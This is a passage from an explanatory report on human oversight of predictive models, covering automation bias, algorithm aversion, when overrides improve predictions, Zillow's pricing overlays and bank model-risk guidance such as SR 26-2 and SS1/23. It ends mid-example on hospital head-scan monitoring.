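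### When the answer is already on the screen

People who start from a given figure tend to adjust it too little, which is known as anchoring. This may be one reason the Greek teachers corrected only part of a wrong grade. A displayed prediction can also affect what evidence people look for. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" beside a scan will probably look for signs of pneumonia, and may find some.

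The obvious countermeasure is to have the person record a judgement before seeing the prediction. In the apartment experiments, this step removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. Prison staff in Catalonia see the prediction first and then record their own judgement.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways of getting people to think before accepting advice from an AI system. Participants either decided first and could then revise their answer, had to wait for the advice, or saw it only if they asked for it. Compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but did not eliminate the problem. Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so an employer can't assume that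 the least careful staff will gain the most.

It is easy to underestimate how long these checks take. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 200 cases takes 100 minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Making an independent judgement on every case, at two minutes each, would take 400 minutes and leave little time for anything else. An organisation could instead require the overseer to record a judgement before seeing the model's prediction on a random 20 cases a day, which would take 40 minutes. This would not protect the other 180 cases from anchoring, but it would show how often the overseer moves towards the prediction when the model is right and when it is wrong.

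Judging before seeing the model's prediction works only if the person can make the judgement. A loan officer can estimate the value of a flat, and a radiologist can name a diagnosis, but few nurses could say without the model whether a patient's risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours is 4% or 8%. For a prediction like that, it would be more useful for the nurse to write down whether the patient needs a doctor now, and then compare this with the alert.

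### When there is no time

An overseer who reviews 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, even without breaks. If it takes six minutes to compare a case's inputs with the original documents and look up a few similar cases, doing this for all 200 would take 20 hours, so the overseer has to skip most of these checks. They will probably skip them when the prediction looks normal, which is also when an input that is plausible but wrong goes unnoticed.

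A minimum review time cannot solve this by itself. If the software kept each case open for six minutes, the overseer would finish 70 cases in seven working hours, and the other 130 would wait until the next day. A maximum caseload is a better rule because it forces the organisation to choose between hiring about two more people, sending fewer cases for review and accepting a shallower check. Hospitals make the same choice when they set an alert threshold according to how many alerts the nurses can handle.

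More time also doesn't guarantee a better search. Forcing people to wait did not remove the effect of rarity. In one of the experiments by Becker and colleagues, planted targets made people spend 8% longer on empty displays. In the eye-tracking experiment, people spent no longer and looked at no more items, but they found more targets because they looked in better places. An employee can read email until a six-minute timer runs out, but a rule that requires evidence, such as the income figure on the payslip, is harder to satisfy without looking.

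An overseer with seven working hours and 200 cases could spend one minute on each of 180 cases and 12 minutes on each of the other 20. An overseer who picks the 20 that look odd will miss errors that look plausible. If the software picks them at random and 4 of the 200 predictions are wrong, the 20 will include at least one error only about one day in three. A random sample is therefore useful for estimating how many errors get through, but it stops few of them. Selective referral, which sends only some cases to a person, usually the uncertain ones, also requires deciding which cases the person should see.

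### When disagreeing is riskier than agreeing

An overseer who accepts a wrong prediction can say that the model recommended it. One who overrides a right prediction has to explain the decision alone. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a probability p that the prediction is wrong, and expects to suffer blame A for accepting a wrong prediction and blame B for overriding a right one. Overriding is then the safer choice only if

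p × A > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B ÷ (A + B).

If overseers are blamed equally for a mistaken override and for following a mistaken prediction, they should override once the prediction is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings five times as much blame, they will wait until they are 83% sure the prediction is wrong. Paperwork can have the same effect. At the Allegheny hotline, workers needed a supervisor's approval to set aside a mandatory flag but not to follow it. The county may well want that imbalance, since leaving a child in danger is the graver mistake, but it should expect workers to correct fewer wrong flags.

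The imbalance can also be reversed. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. In a profession with that attitude, a doctor may find it safer to ignore the model.

Making people answerable for their accuracy can help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. By contrast, an overseer whose manager counts only closed cases has a good reason to agree with the model quickly. The manager could instead review a random sample of accepted predictions alongside the overrides, and ask for a short reason in both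 cases.

Warning people that the model makes mistakes takes less effort, and it makes them feel somewhat freer to disagree. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such a warning in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, using an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells, which most participants could do easily. A simulated AI system advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong about ten of them, all of the same type. The participants then classified 25 more pictures without advice.

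In the first experiment, 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about accuracy. The table shows how often they misclassified the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

| What the students read | With the AI's wrong advice | Later, without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
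| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy. Their results were in that direction, but the difference between the two messages was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no information, in the second half of the pictures with advice. By then, the students without a warning had begun to follow the wrong advice more often.

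A second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, gives firmer support for warnings in general. The half who read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes misclassified about 17% of the critical pictures while the AI was advising them, compared with about 30% for those who read no warning. In the first experiment, the messages made no difference on pictures where the advice was right, so the students had not become suspicious of all the AI's advice.

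But the task was easy, and anyone who looked carefully could see that the AI was wrong. A warning would have done little to help the people who predicted test ranks, because nothing on their screens revealed the large errors. In a third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked without it. Each participant also took part in only one session, whereas an overseer who sees the same warning every morning may stop reading it by the second week.

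The students who received no information about accuracy later guessed that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, which was fairly close to the true figure of 17%. They had still followed much of the wrong advice. Knowing that a model makes mistakes is not enough to identify which recommendations to doubt.

### When skills fade

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can undermine the person who is supposed to supervise it. She was writing about industrial plants such as steelworks and chemical plants, as well as aircraft, but her argument applies to predictions too. It has several steps:

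1. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and leave people with whatever the machine cannot do.
2. The remaining human job is mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
3. People cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens.
4. They also lose the skill to take over, because they no longer practise it.
5. The machine tends to fail in unusual situations, so the person who takes over needs to be more skilled than before, not less.

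The argument is most troubling for reliable systems, because an overseer whose model fails only twice a year gets only two chances a year to practise handling failures. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most investment in training. Her remedies included regular periods of manual work and practice on simulators.

This loss of skill may already be visible in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI assistance at Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software that points out possible growths. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in a smaller share of these examinations after the software arrived. This is compatible with the trial in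 which such software raised detection, because that trial measured what doctors found with its help.

The observational study compared two periods without a control group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed between the periods could account for some of the decline. For example, doctors might find adenomas in 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. If the share of older patients then fell from 50% to 30%, the overall detection rate would fall from 30% to 26%, even if every doctor searched as well as before. A heavier workload could have a similar effect. Even if the software caused the decline, doctors may have paid less attention because they knew that nothing would point out what they missed, and that could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

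A stronger test would introduce the software at different centres on random dates, then compare the unaided results of doctors who already had it with those of doctors still waiting. If that confirmed the decline, it would also cast some doubt on the usual remedy of regular unaided practice. The doctors in the Polish study still did some examinations without the software, which apparently wasn't enough to prevent the decline. They may have needed more unaided practice, or feedback on what they had missed.

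People can also learn to make the same mistakes as a model. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, some participants who had followed the AI's wrong advice made the same error after the AI was switched off. A similar habit in an overseer would be hard to notice, because the person's own judgement would appear to confirm the model's. Regular tests on cases with known answers would reveal the habit, provided the answers did not come from the model.

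### The opposite failure

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies in which people chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. In three, participants predicted how well business students had done on their course. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants saw a series of the model's forecasts with the true results before deciding whether the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would determine their bonus.

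The model was more accurate in every study, and on the airline task it made about half as much error as the participants. But people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform, 83% saw the model do better, but this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model make relatively small errors reliably lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing the human make larger ones usually did not lower their confidence in the human.

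This is algorithm aversion, and an overseer is especially prone to it because the job is to look for the model's errors. The countermeasures to automation bias can easily make it worse. An employee whose queue of 200 cases contains 4 real errors and 6 planted ones may come to think the model is wrong 5% of the time instead of 2%. The software should therefore show a notice after every planted case that the model did not make that mistake. Warnings can also make people overestimate the error rate. The students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct later guessed that 35% had been wrong, about twice the true figure.

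Recording a judgement first gives the person a forecast of their own to defend. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecast than over their own, although the two results come from separate experiments. If managers look only for missed errors, the overseer can avoid all blame by overriding everything. In the earlier example, moving from the stricter criterion to the neutral one would catch 0.6 more errors a day but add 18 needless overrides, and a manager who counted only the errors caught would see this as an improvement.

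Showing people that the model is better may not be enough, since most of those who saw both forecasters had seen the model predict more accurately. An organisation can at least find out whether its staff have become too suspicious. Along with the six planted errors, it could plant six correct predictions that look strange, such as a low risk of default for an applicant with no credit history and a large deposit. An overseer who rejects five of each catches 83% of the planted errors, but is rejecting whatever looks unusual.

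## When does overriding the model improve a prediction?

An overseer who catches many of a model's errors can still make its predictions worse overall, because some overrides replace a right prediction with a wrong one. Whether overriding helps depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the overseer chooses which predictions to override.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions, so that overriding a wrong one makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Let e be the model's error rate, H the overseer's hit rate and F the false alarm rate. Per prediction, the overseer removes e × H errors and adds (1 − e) × F new ones. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if

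e × H > (1 − e) × F, which means H ÷ F > (1 − e) ÷ e.

The table applies this to 1,000 predictions and an overseer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Model's error rate | Errors before | Errors corrected | Right predictions spoiled | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 |
| 30% | 300 | 180 | 70 | 190 |

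The same overseer makes predictions worse in the first two rows and better in the last two. The model's break-even error rate is F ÷ (H + F), which is about 14% here. A simpler test is whether more than half of the overrides are right. With a 10% error rate, 60 of the 150 overrides are right, and with 20%, 120 of 200 are.

Accurate models are very hard to improve on. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, overriding it reduces errors only if the hit rate is more than 49 times the false alarm rate. With the stricter criterion, the employee who reviewed 200 loan predictions a day, 4 of them wrong, corrected 2.8 errors but overrode 13 right predictions, so the daily errors would rise from 4 to about 14. Someone equally good at telling right predictions from wrong ones could reduce errors only by overriding far less often. The best policy would be about one override a day, which would reduce the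 daily errors only from 4 to 3.6.

The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment corrected 46% of wrong suggestions and changed 18% of right ones. By the same rule, they would improve on a tool that was wrong more than 28% of the time. The inexperienced radiologists would improve only on one that was wrong more than half the time. These thresholds are rough, because people's hit and false alarm rates change when the tool errs less often. When there are more than two possible answers, the hit rate in the formula should count only the overrides that reach the right answer.

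### When one kind of error is worse

Counting errors treats a missed emergency and a needless bedside visit as equally bad. Let m be the number of needless visits that do as much harm as one missed patient. An overseer who sets aside alerts avoids a needless visit when the alert was wrong and misses a patient when it was right. Setting alerts aside therefore reduces harm only if

H ÷ F > m × (1 − e) ÷ e,

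where e is the share of alerts that are wrong. The nurse who set aside 60 wrong alerts and 2 right ones did more good than harm only if one missed patient is less serious than 30 needless visits.

For overrides that add an alert instead of setting one aside, the formula uses 1 ÷ m in place of m. Suppose nurses also call a doctor to 50 patients who had no alert, and 5 of them are deteriorating. The doctor makes 9 needless visits for each deteriorating patient found, so these calls are worthwhile if m is above 9. A hospital that puts m at 40 should let its nurses add alerts but, at the nurses' present accuracy, should not let them set alerts aside.

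### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Sales forecasting provides large-scale evidence about overrides, because planners at companies that sell goods routinely change the software's forecasts and can soon compare them with actual sales. If the software forecasts 600 units and a planner raises this to 650, the change helps only if sales exceed 625, the midpoint. In general, an adjustment has to be in the right direction and less than twice the size of the model's error to improve the forecast.

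Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. In three of the companies, adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help most, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe the companies as a retailer and three manufacturers of food, medicines and cleaning products. They report that planners changed an average of 75% of forecasts, but that figure describes the manufacturers better than the whole data set. In the records from Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, the manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts and the retailer only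 8% to 14%. The overall share was 19% because the retailer supplied most of the 66,068 records.

At the manufacturers, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. The pharmaceutical company alone spent about 80 hours a month on its review meetings. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 points. Part of that difference may come from how the error was measured. A forecast can be more than 100% too high but never more than 100% too low, so a few very large overestimates can raise the average a lot. But downward adjustments also did better on median errors, which extreme cases barely affect.

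The researchers think that because large mistakes attract senior managers' attention, planners make large changes only when they have a good reason, such as reliable news of an event missing from the software's data. They often make small changes without such a reason. If this is correct, telling planners to make bigger changes wouldn't improve forecasts, because the size of a change is only a sign that the planner knew something. The upward errors seem to come from optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

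The retailer's planners raised the average error from 32% to 65% when they adjusted forecasts upward. They were often estimating how much stock would avoid empty shelves, rather than forecasting the most likely sales. That is sensible when running out costs more than overstocking, but other managers would read the number as a sales forecast. The retailer also had not worked out how much risk of a stock-out it should accept.

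Telling forecasters to keep stock targets out of their sales forecasts may not be enough. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters. It found that forecasters frequently build stock targets into their forecasts even when told not to, and that high targets push forecasts up further during sales promotions. It is safer to record the sales forecast first and have someone add the safety stock as a separate number.

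Newer evidence is less favourable to planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Large downward changes again did well, but there was little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or weak cues instead. In a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin mention that a large error in the previous forecast may prompt an adjustment, which resembles algorithm aversion. If that error was random, it is a poor reason to change the next forecast.

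### Measuring what each person adds

Forecast value added is how much one step in a forecasting process reduces error compared with the step before. Suppose a company records the forecast at every step and gets the following average errors over a year.

| Step | Average error | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last month's sales | 20% | |
| Statistical model | 15% | 5 points |
| Planner's adjustment | 13% | 2 points |
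| Sales manager's adjustment | 16% | −3 points |

The company would get a better forecast by stopping after the planner's revision. It would miss this if it compared the final forecast only with a repeat of last month's sales, because the final forecast is better than that. It can discover this only if it saves each version, including the model's original output, before the next person changes it.

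A demand forecasting textbook published by Manning treats this measure as essential for holding contributors accountable, but warns that it does not explain why some of them struggle to add value. The measure is also noisy for people who make few changes. A planner whose adjustments help and harm equally often would still get 12 or more right out of 20 about a quarter of the time, but would rarely get 120 or more right out of 200.

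Showing people their results may not change their behaviour. The 2006 paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants kept making harmful adjustments even though the screen showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Correcting the adjustments afterwards may work better. If a planner's upward changes have on average been twice as large as they should be, software can halve the next one, so that a forecast raised from 600 to 700 becomes 650. The 147,000-forecast analysis found that a correction of this general kind was effective. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, describes research by Brau and colleagues in which software detected and corrected the bias in people's adjustments. This did better than uncorrected adjustment in the laboratory and in most of the field tests.

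### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate than sales forecasts. In American courts, a judge may decide whether to release a defendant before the case ends, often with a recommendation from a risk-prediction algorithm. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, no one can observe whether the defendant would have missed court or been rearrested after release, just as a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

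In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) approached this problem by developing quasi-experimental methods, which use variation that arises in ordinary practice instead of a deliberate experiment. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. By the break-even rule, random overrides improve only a model that is wrong more than half the time, because their hit and false alarm rates are equal.

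The successful minority is probably only about six judges, since *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judicial decisions, gives the sample as 62. The data come from one US city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The review also reports that when the researchers gave a statistical model additional information, it became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. This suggests that the successful judges were better at picking out the relevant parts of that information, though six judges are too few to settle it.

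A court or company that wants to let only its best overseers override the model would first have to check that they were skilled and not just lucky. If 62 people each made 20 overrides by tossing a coin, about 16 of them would get at least 12 right. The organisation should therefore choose overseers using one set of cases and test them on another.

These results fit Meehl's count of the older comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction, which rarely favoured the clinician. But those studies mostly compared a person with a formula across all cases, whereas an overseer can choose when to step in. An overseer who predicts less accurately than the model overall can therefore still reduce its errors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a person only 70%. If the person replaced the model in 1,000 cases, errors would rise from 100 to 300. If the person overrode 10 of those predictions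 because of a decisive fact, and was right about 8 of them, errors would fall to 94.

People also sometimes use discretion to decide how to act on a prediction rather than to correct it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes college advisers who get information from students that the algorithm lacks, and use it to choose what help to offer. An adviser can accept that a student is at high risk of dropping out and still decide that another tutoring session would be pointless because the student's main problem is money. It would be wrong to count this as an override of the risk score, which the adviser accepted.

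### Zillow Offers

In 2018 the American property website Zillow began to buy homes. Its new business, Zillow Offers, used software to decide how much to offer, made light repairs and resold the homes quickly. Zillow planned to earn fees on each sale and aimed to keep its gain or loss on each home within 2%, so a valuation error of a few per cent could decide whether a purchase made sense.

Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that Zillow at first hired local estate agents to estimate each price, compared their figures with the algorithm's and had a second team in Seattle check the offers. Under chief executive Rich Barton, the company then minimised these checks to make offers faster and cut costs. By the spring of 2021 the model had underestimated how fast house prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low to win as many homes as it wanted. An unnamed source said the company "turned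 up the dials" in the second quarter.

The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by shareholders who later sued, gives a more detailed account. It draws on press reports and anonymous former employees, and no court has ruled on whether it is true. It alleges that Zillow added overlays to the prices its algorithm and analysts had produced because it wanted to catch up with its competitor Opendoor. One former employee believed that the first overlay raised offers by about 4% on average, and that the total had reached 7% to 8% by July. On a $400,000 home, a 4% increase would add $16,000 and an 8% increase would add $32,000.

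Another former employee described pricing a home at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000. Analysts could change other values in the spreadsheet but not this one. He said that when analysts complained, the machine-learning team insisted the amounts were correct.

Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. It did not have enough staff or contractors to renovate them all. Bloomberg found that the median time between purchase and sale rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October, which added interest, taxes and other costs. KeyBanc analyzed a sample of Zillow's homes and found that two thirds were listed for less than Zillow had paid. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and write down the value of its homes by as much as $569 million, or about $30,000 per home.

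The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let most of the shareholders' claims proceed in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022). At that stage the judge had to assume the alleged facts were true. A trial was due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, but it will probably not take place because Zillow agreed on 28 October 2026 to pay $212.5 million (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The company admitted no wrongdoing, and a judge still has to approve the settlement. The case was about whether Zillow had misled its investors, so even a verdict might not have established how much of the loss came from the overlays.

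### What failed at Zillow?

If the algorithm failed, the natural lesson is to improve it, use it on fewer homes and bring back the people who checked its prices. If managers instead overrode a usable algorithm, better software would not have helped, because they could have added 7% to its prices too. The lesson would then be to control who may make such adjustments and on what evidence.

Both accounts are partly true. The model's forecasts were too low in early 2021, so there was a case for raising them. But an overlay, like a planner's adjustment, helps only if it is less than twice the model's error. Adding 7% makes valuations more accurate only if they were more than 3.5% too low. If they were 3% too low, the overlay would leave them about 4% too high.

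Zillow had some evidence of how much it could raise its offers. It reported a first-quarter return of 5.49% before interest, well above its 2% limit. Offers about 5% higher would have used up nearly all of that return, so an average overlay of 7% to 8% would have made sense only if prices kept rising quickly. The comparison is rough because Zillow had bought most of the homes it sold that quarter in earlier months.

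The former employees also disagreed about what the overlay was. One said that Zillow added it to the calculated price without changing the algorithms. The analyst who saw $75,000 added believed it was the machine-learning team's forecast of the home's value 60 to 90 days later, but he gave no specific basis for this. If he was right, one model's output was overriding the analysts, and the lesson is almost the reverse, because the people who doubted the number had no power to change it.

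Zillow could still have overpaid if its valuations had been right on average, because homeowners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of the offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept 40% of the high offers and 10% of the low ones, four in five purchases are overpriced and the company overpays by 3% on average. An overlay makes all the offers more attractive, including those that were already too high. Somebody who visits the house can notice a problem that the owner knows about but the model's data don't include, such as a damp basement. This is a good argument for the checks that Zillow had reduced.

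Zillow may also have made the retailer's mistake of using one number for two purposes. A company can reasonably pay more than a home is worth to gain market share. If it records the home's value as $400,000 and the deliberate premium as $20,000, it can later check whether the valuation was wrong or the premium was too expensive, which it can't do if it records only a $420,000 offer.

### Overrides worth keeping

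The supply-chain and bail studies both suggest that overrides help when the person knows something specific that the model doesn't, and uses it well. The overseer should therefore write down the fact behind each override, where it came from and whether the model already uses it. The fact should be specific, such as "customer confirmed an order of 5,000 units" rather than "the forecast looks low". In the survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording reasons because they believe it would prevent mistakes, but they did not test its effect separately.

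Recorded reasons for overriding a model are most useful once the outcomes are known. Suppose a planner makes 200 changes to a model's predictions in a year, and an analyst sorts them by reason.

| Reason for the change | Closer to actual sales | Further from actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed a large order | 32 | 8 |
| Planned promotion | 33 | 27 |
| Last month's forecast was too low | 42 | 58 |
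| All changes | 107 | 93 |

The rows show that the planner should keep making the first kind of change and stop making the third, even though the total makes the planner's changes look barely useful. For promotions, the analyst should check whether the changes were too large, since changes half the size in the same direction might have helped more often. If confirmed orders keep coming up, the company can add them to the model's inputs so that the planner no longer has to correct for them by hand.

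The analyst should also compare the sizes of the errors, because one disastrous change can outweigh ten small improvements. Fildes and Goodwin recommend examining the causes of large errors, without blame, to improve forecasts. But reviewing only the failures can mislead. The former Zillow analyst said he reviewed homes that had not sold and always concluded they would have sold at his lower price. He was judging his own estimates, and nobody can observe what would have happened at that price.

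An overlay needs stricter rules than a single override because it moves many predictions in the same direction, so its errors do not cancel out. If a lender adds two percentage points to every predicted default risk because it expects a recession, it should record the reason, the loans affected and the date the overlay will end unless someone renews it. It should also keep the original predictions so it can check whether the overlay helped. If the model predicted 4% and the overlay raised this to 6%, a default rate of 5.5% would support the overlay, while 4.2% would not. The lender would need enough loans to distinguish these rates, and should check safe and risky borrowers separately.

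## How do organisations assign the responsibility?

An organisation needs to assign specific people to keep the original predictions, record the reasons for overrides and end overlays on time, or these jobs probably won't get done. Banks have the most developed system for dividing this work, partly because their supervisors have long issued guidance on model risk, the danger of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs.

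### Who does what in a bank

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict loan defaults. Developers choose the data, build the model and test it. Users, such as lending managers, base decisions on its predictions. Validators look for errors and limitations, usually before the bank starts using the model and periodically afterwards. Internal auditors check that the validation was rigorous and that everyone followed the bank's policies, generally without repeating the tests. If the validators report that the model predicts too few defaults among self-employed borrowers, an auditor asks who received the report and what they did about it.

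A good validator provides effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve defines as critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. A reviewer without expertise might approve a loan-default model because it is right 97% of the time, without noticing that it never predicts a default and that 97% of borrowers repay. The model's developer would notice, but is not independent and may not want to report the problem a week before the launch. According to the shareholders, Zillow's analysts had the expertise but lacked the standing in the organisation to get changes made.

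The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) listed the conditions slightly differently, as incentives, competence and influence. Independence does not always ensure good incentives, because a validator may work in a separate department and still have a bonus that depends on how many models she approves.

### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter document, SR 26-2. They kept its main elements for judging whether a model works, including outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. If the errors are large or repeatedly exceed the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the comparison also helps to test that judgement.

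Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Its frequency depends on how important the model is and whether new data are available. The regulators advise banks to identify the individuals responsible for each key activity, from development to monitoring, and to watch for conflicts of interest between them.

A bank that buys a model from a vendor may never see the code or the data behind it. Regulators still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and compare its predictions with real outcomes. The hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model had good reason to do the same.

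The regulators aim SR 26-2 mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many or complex models. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new guidance.

The guidance excludes generative AI, such as large language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that used a language model to predict defaults would therefore have to design its own controls, although it could follow the guidance if it used a conventional statistical model for the same loans. The regulators plan to ask banks for information about these systems, but had not yet done so in July 2026, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management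 Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

SR 26-2 also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the regulators keep the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk.

### Is the flexibility a good idea?

Orrick reports that people had applied the old guidance, SR 11-7, more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. Banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year. If a bank has 300 models and each review takes two weeks, that is 600 weeks of work a year. If 200 of the models have little effect on any decision, a two-day check may be enough for each of them. Those checks would take 80 weeks, leaving more than five weeks for each of the other 100 models.

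The regulators also now put more weight on the rigour of a review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. This is reasonable up to a point, since a separate department can approve models without properly checking them, and a small bank may employ only one person who understands its models. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion article that is fairly critical of it.

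The article mainly objects that the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI without putting anything in place of the old rules. According to the article, they wrote SR 11-7 after the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks had relied on risk models with too little independent challenge. It praises SR 11-7 for naming an owner and a validator for each model. SR 26-2 still recommends naming the people responsible, so the article's objection applies mostly to AI agents.

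The promise not to criticise banks may matter more for ordinary prediction models. A validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could once warn her managers that examiners would object. Now she can do so only if the problem is a breach of law or an unsafe practice, and the bank may have used the model for years before it becomes one. According to the American Banker article, examiners will probably keep asking about effective challenge anyway. The article also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the regulators called it guidance.

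Orrick also lists topics that the regulators dropped, including early-warning measures and override analysis. Dropping override analysis saves little work, since a bank that already logs its overrides only has to compare them with outcomes.

### The British version

The British Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) took effect in May 2024. It covers banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

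The regulator expects every model to have an owner who is accountable for its performance. Users are accountable for considering the model's known limitations when they use it. Validators should report to different managers from the developers and owners, and should be able to take concerns to the board. Owners, users and validators share responsibility for monitoring, so each could easily leave it to the others unless the bank defines who does what.

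At least one senior manager is accountable for the whole arrangement, and the bank must record this in that person's formal statement of responsibilities. This manager's duties may include making sure that validation is independent, the teams have enough resources and somebody fixes the problems they find. Owners, developers and users remain responsible for their own models.

SS1/23 groups overlays and overrides as "post-model adjustments". A bank should record why it made an adjustment, how it calculated the amount and when it will reduce or remove it. Adjustments to important models need approval from senior management or a committee, and all adjustments need an independent review. Reports to decision-makers should show the results with and without the adjustment. This rule would have kept Zillow's overlays separate from its valuations. If a bank keeps making the same adjustment, it should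 consider whether the model is faulty. SR 26-2 mentions overlays only briefly, as one possible response to a model that no longer performs well, and contains no procedure for ending them.

The principles of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority apply to all types of model, whatever the technology, according to the web page that introduces them, *SS1/23* (2023). In October 2025, the regulator met 21 firms to discuss how to apply the principles to AI and machine learning, according to *PRA*, a news summary by the law firm CMS.

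Still, the Prudential Regulation Authority clarified in April 2026 that a bank does not have to meet these expectations to get an internal model approved (*LIAF01/26*, 2026). A newly approved bank has 12 months to meet them.

### Reading head scans in a hospital

In a hospital, the people who check a model usually also care for patients. Gaube and colleagues describe in detail how a radiology department might oversee a tool for detecting bleeding on head scans. They based this example on their own expertise, not on observation of a particular hospital.

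The reading radiologist compares the tool's output with the scan, the patient's history and any earlier scans. She can override the tool, ask for a second opinion or alert the surgeons. A senior radiologist audits decisions across many cases. The clinical safety officer watches for signs of drift, such as a change in the alert rate, a cluster of overrides or a run of IT faults.

The reading radiologist should report errors to the clinical lead and a committee, who review them weekly or monthly, and sooner after an incident or a software update. If they find a pattern, the committee may restrict the tool to certain patients, or the clinical lead may suspend it and inform the vendor. The radiologists then need to hear about the decision, because they may otherwise keep relying on the tool for patients it no longer suits.

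Suppose a hospital reads 1,200 head scans a month from eight scanners, and 120 of the scans show bleeding. The tool flags 108 of those 120 and, wrongly, 54 of the others. Then a software update doubles the false flags from one scanner, from about 7 a month to about 14. The warning could get lost in several places:

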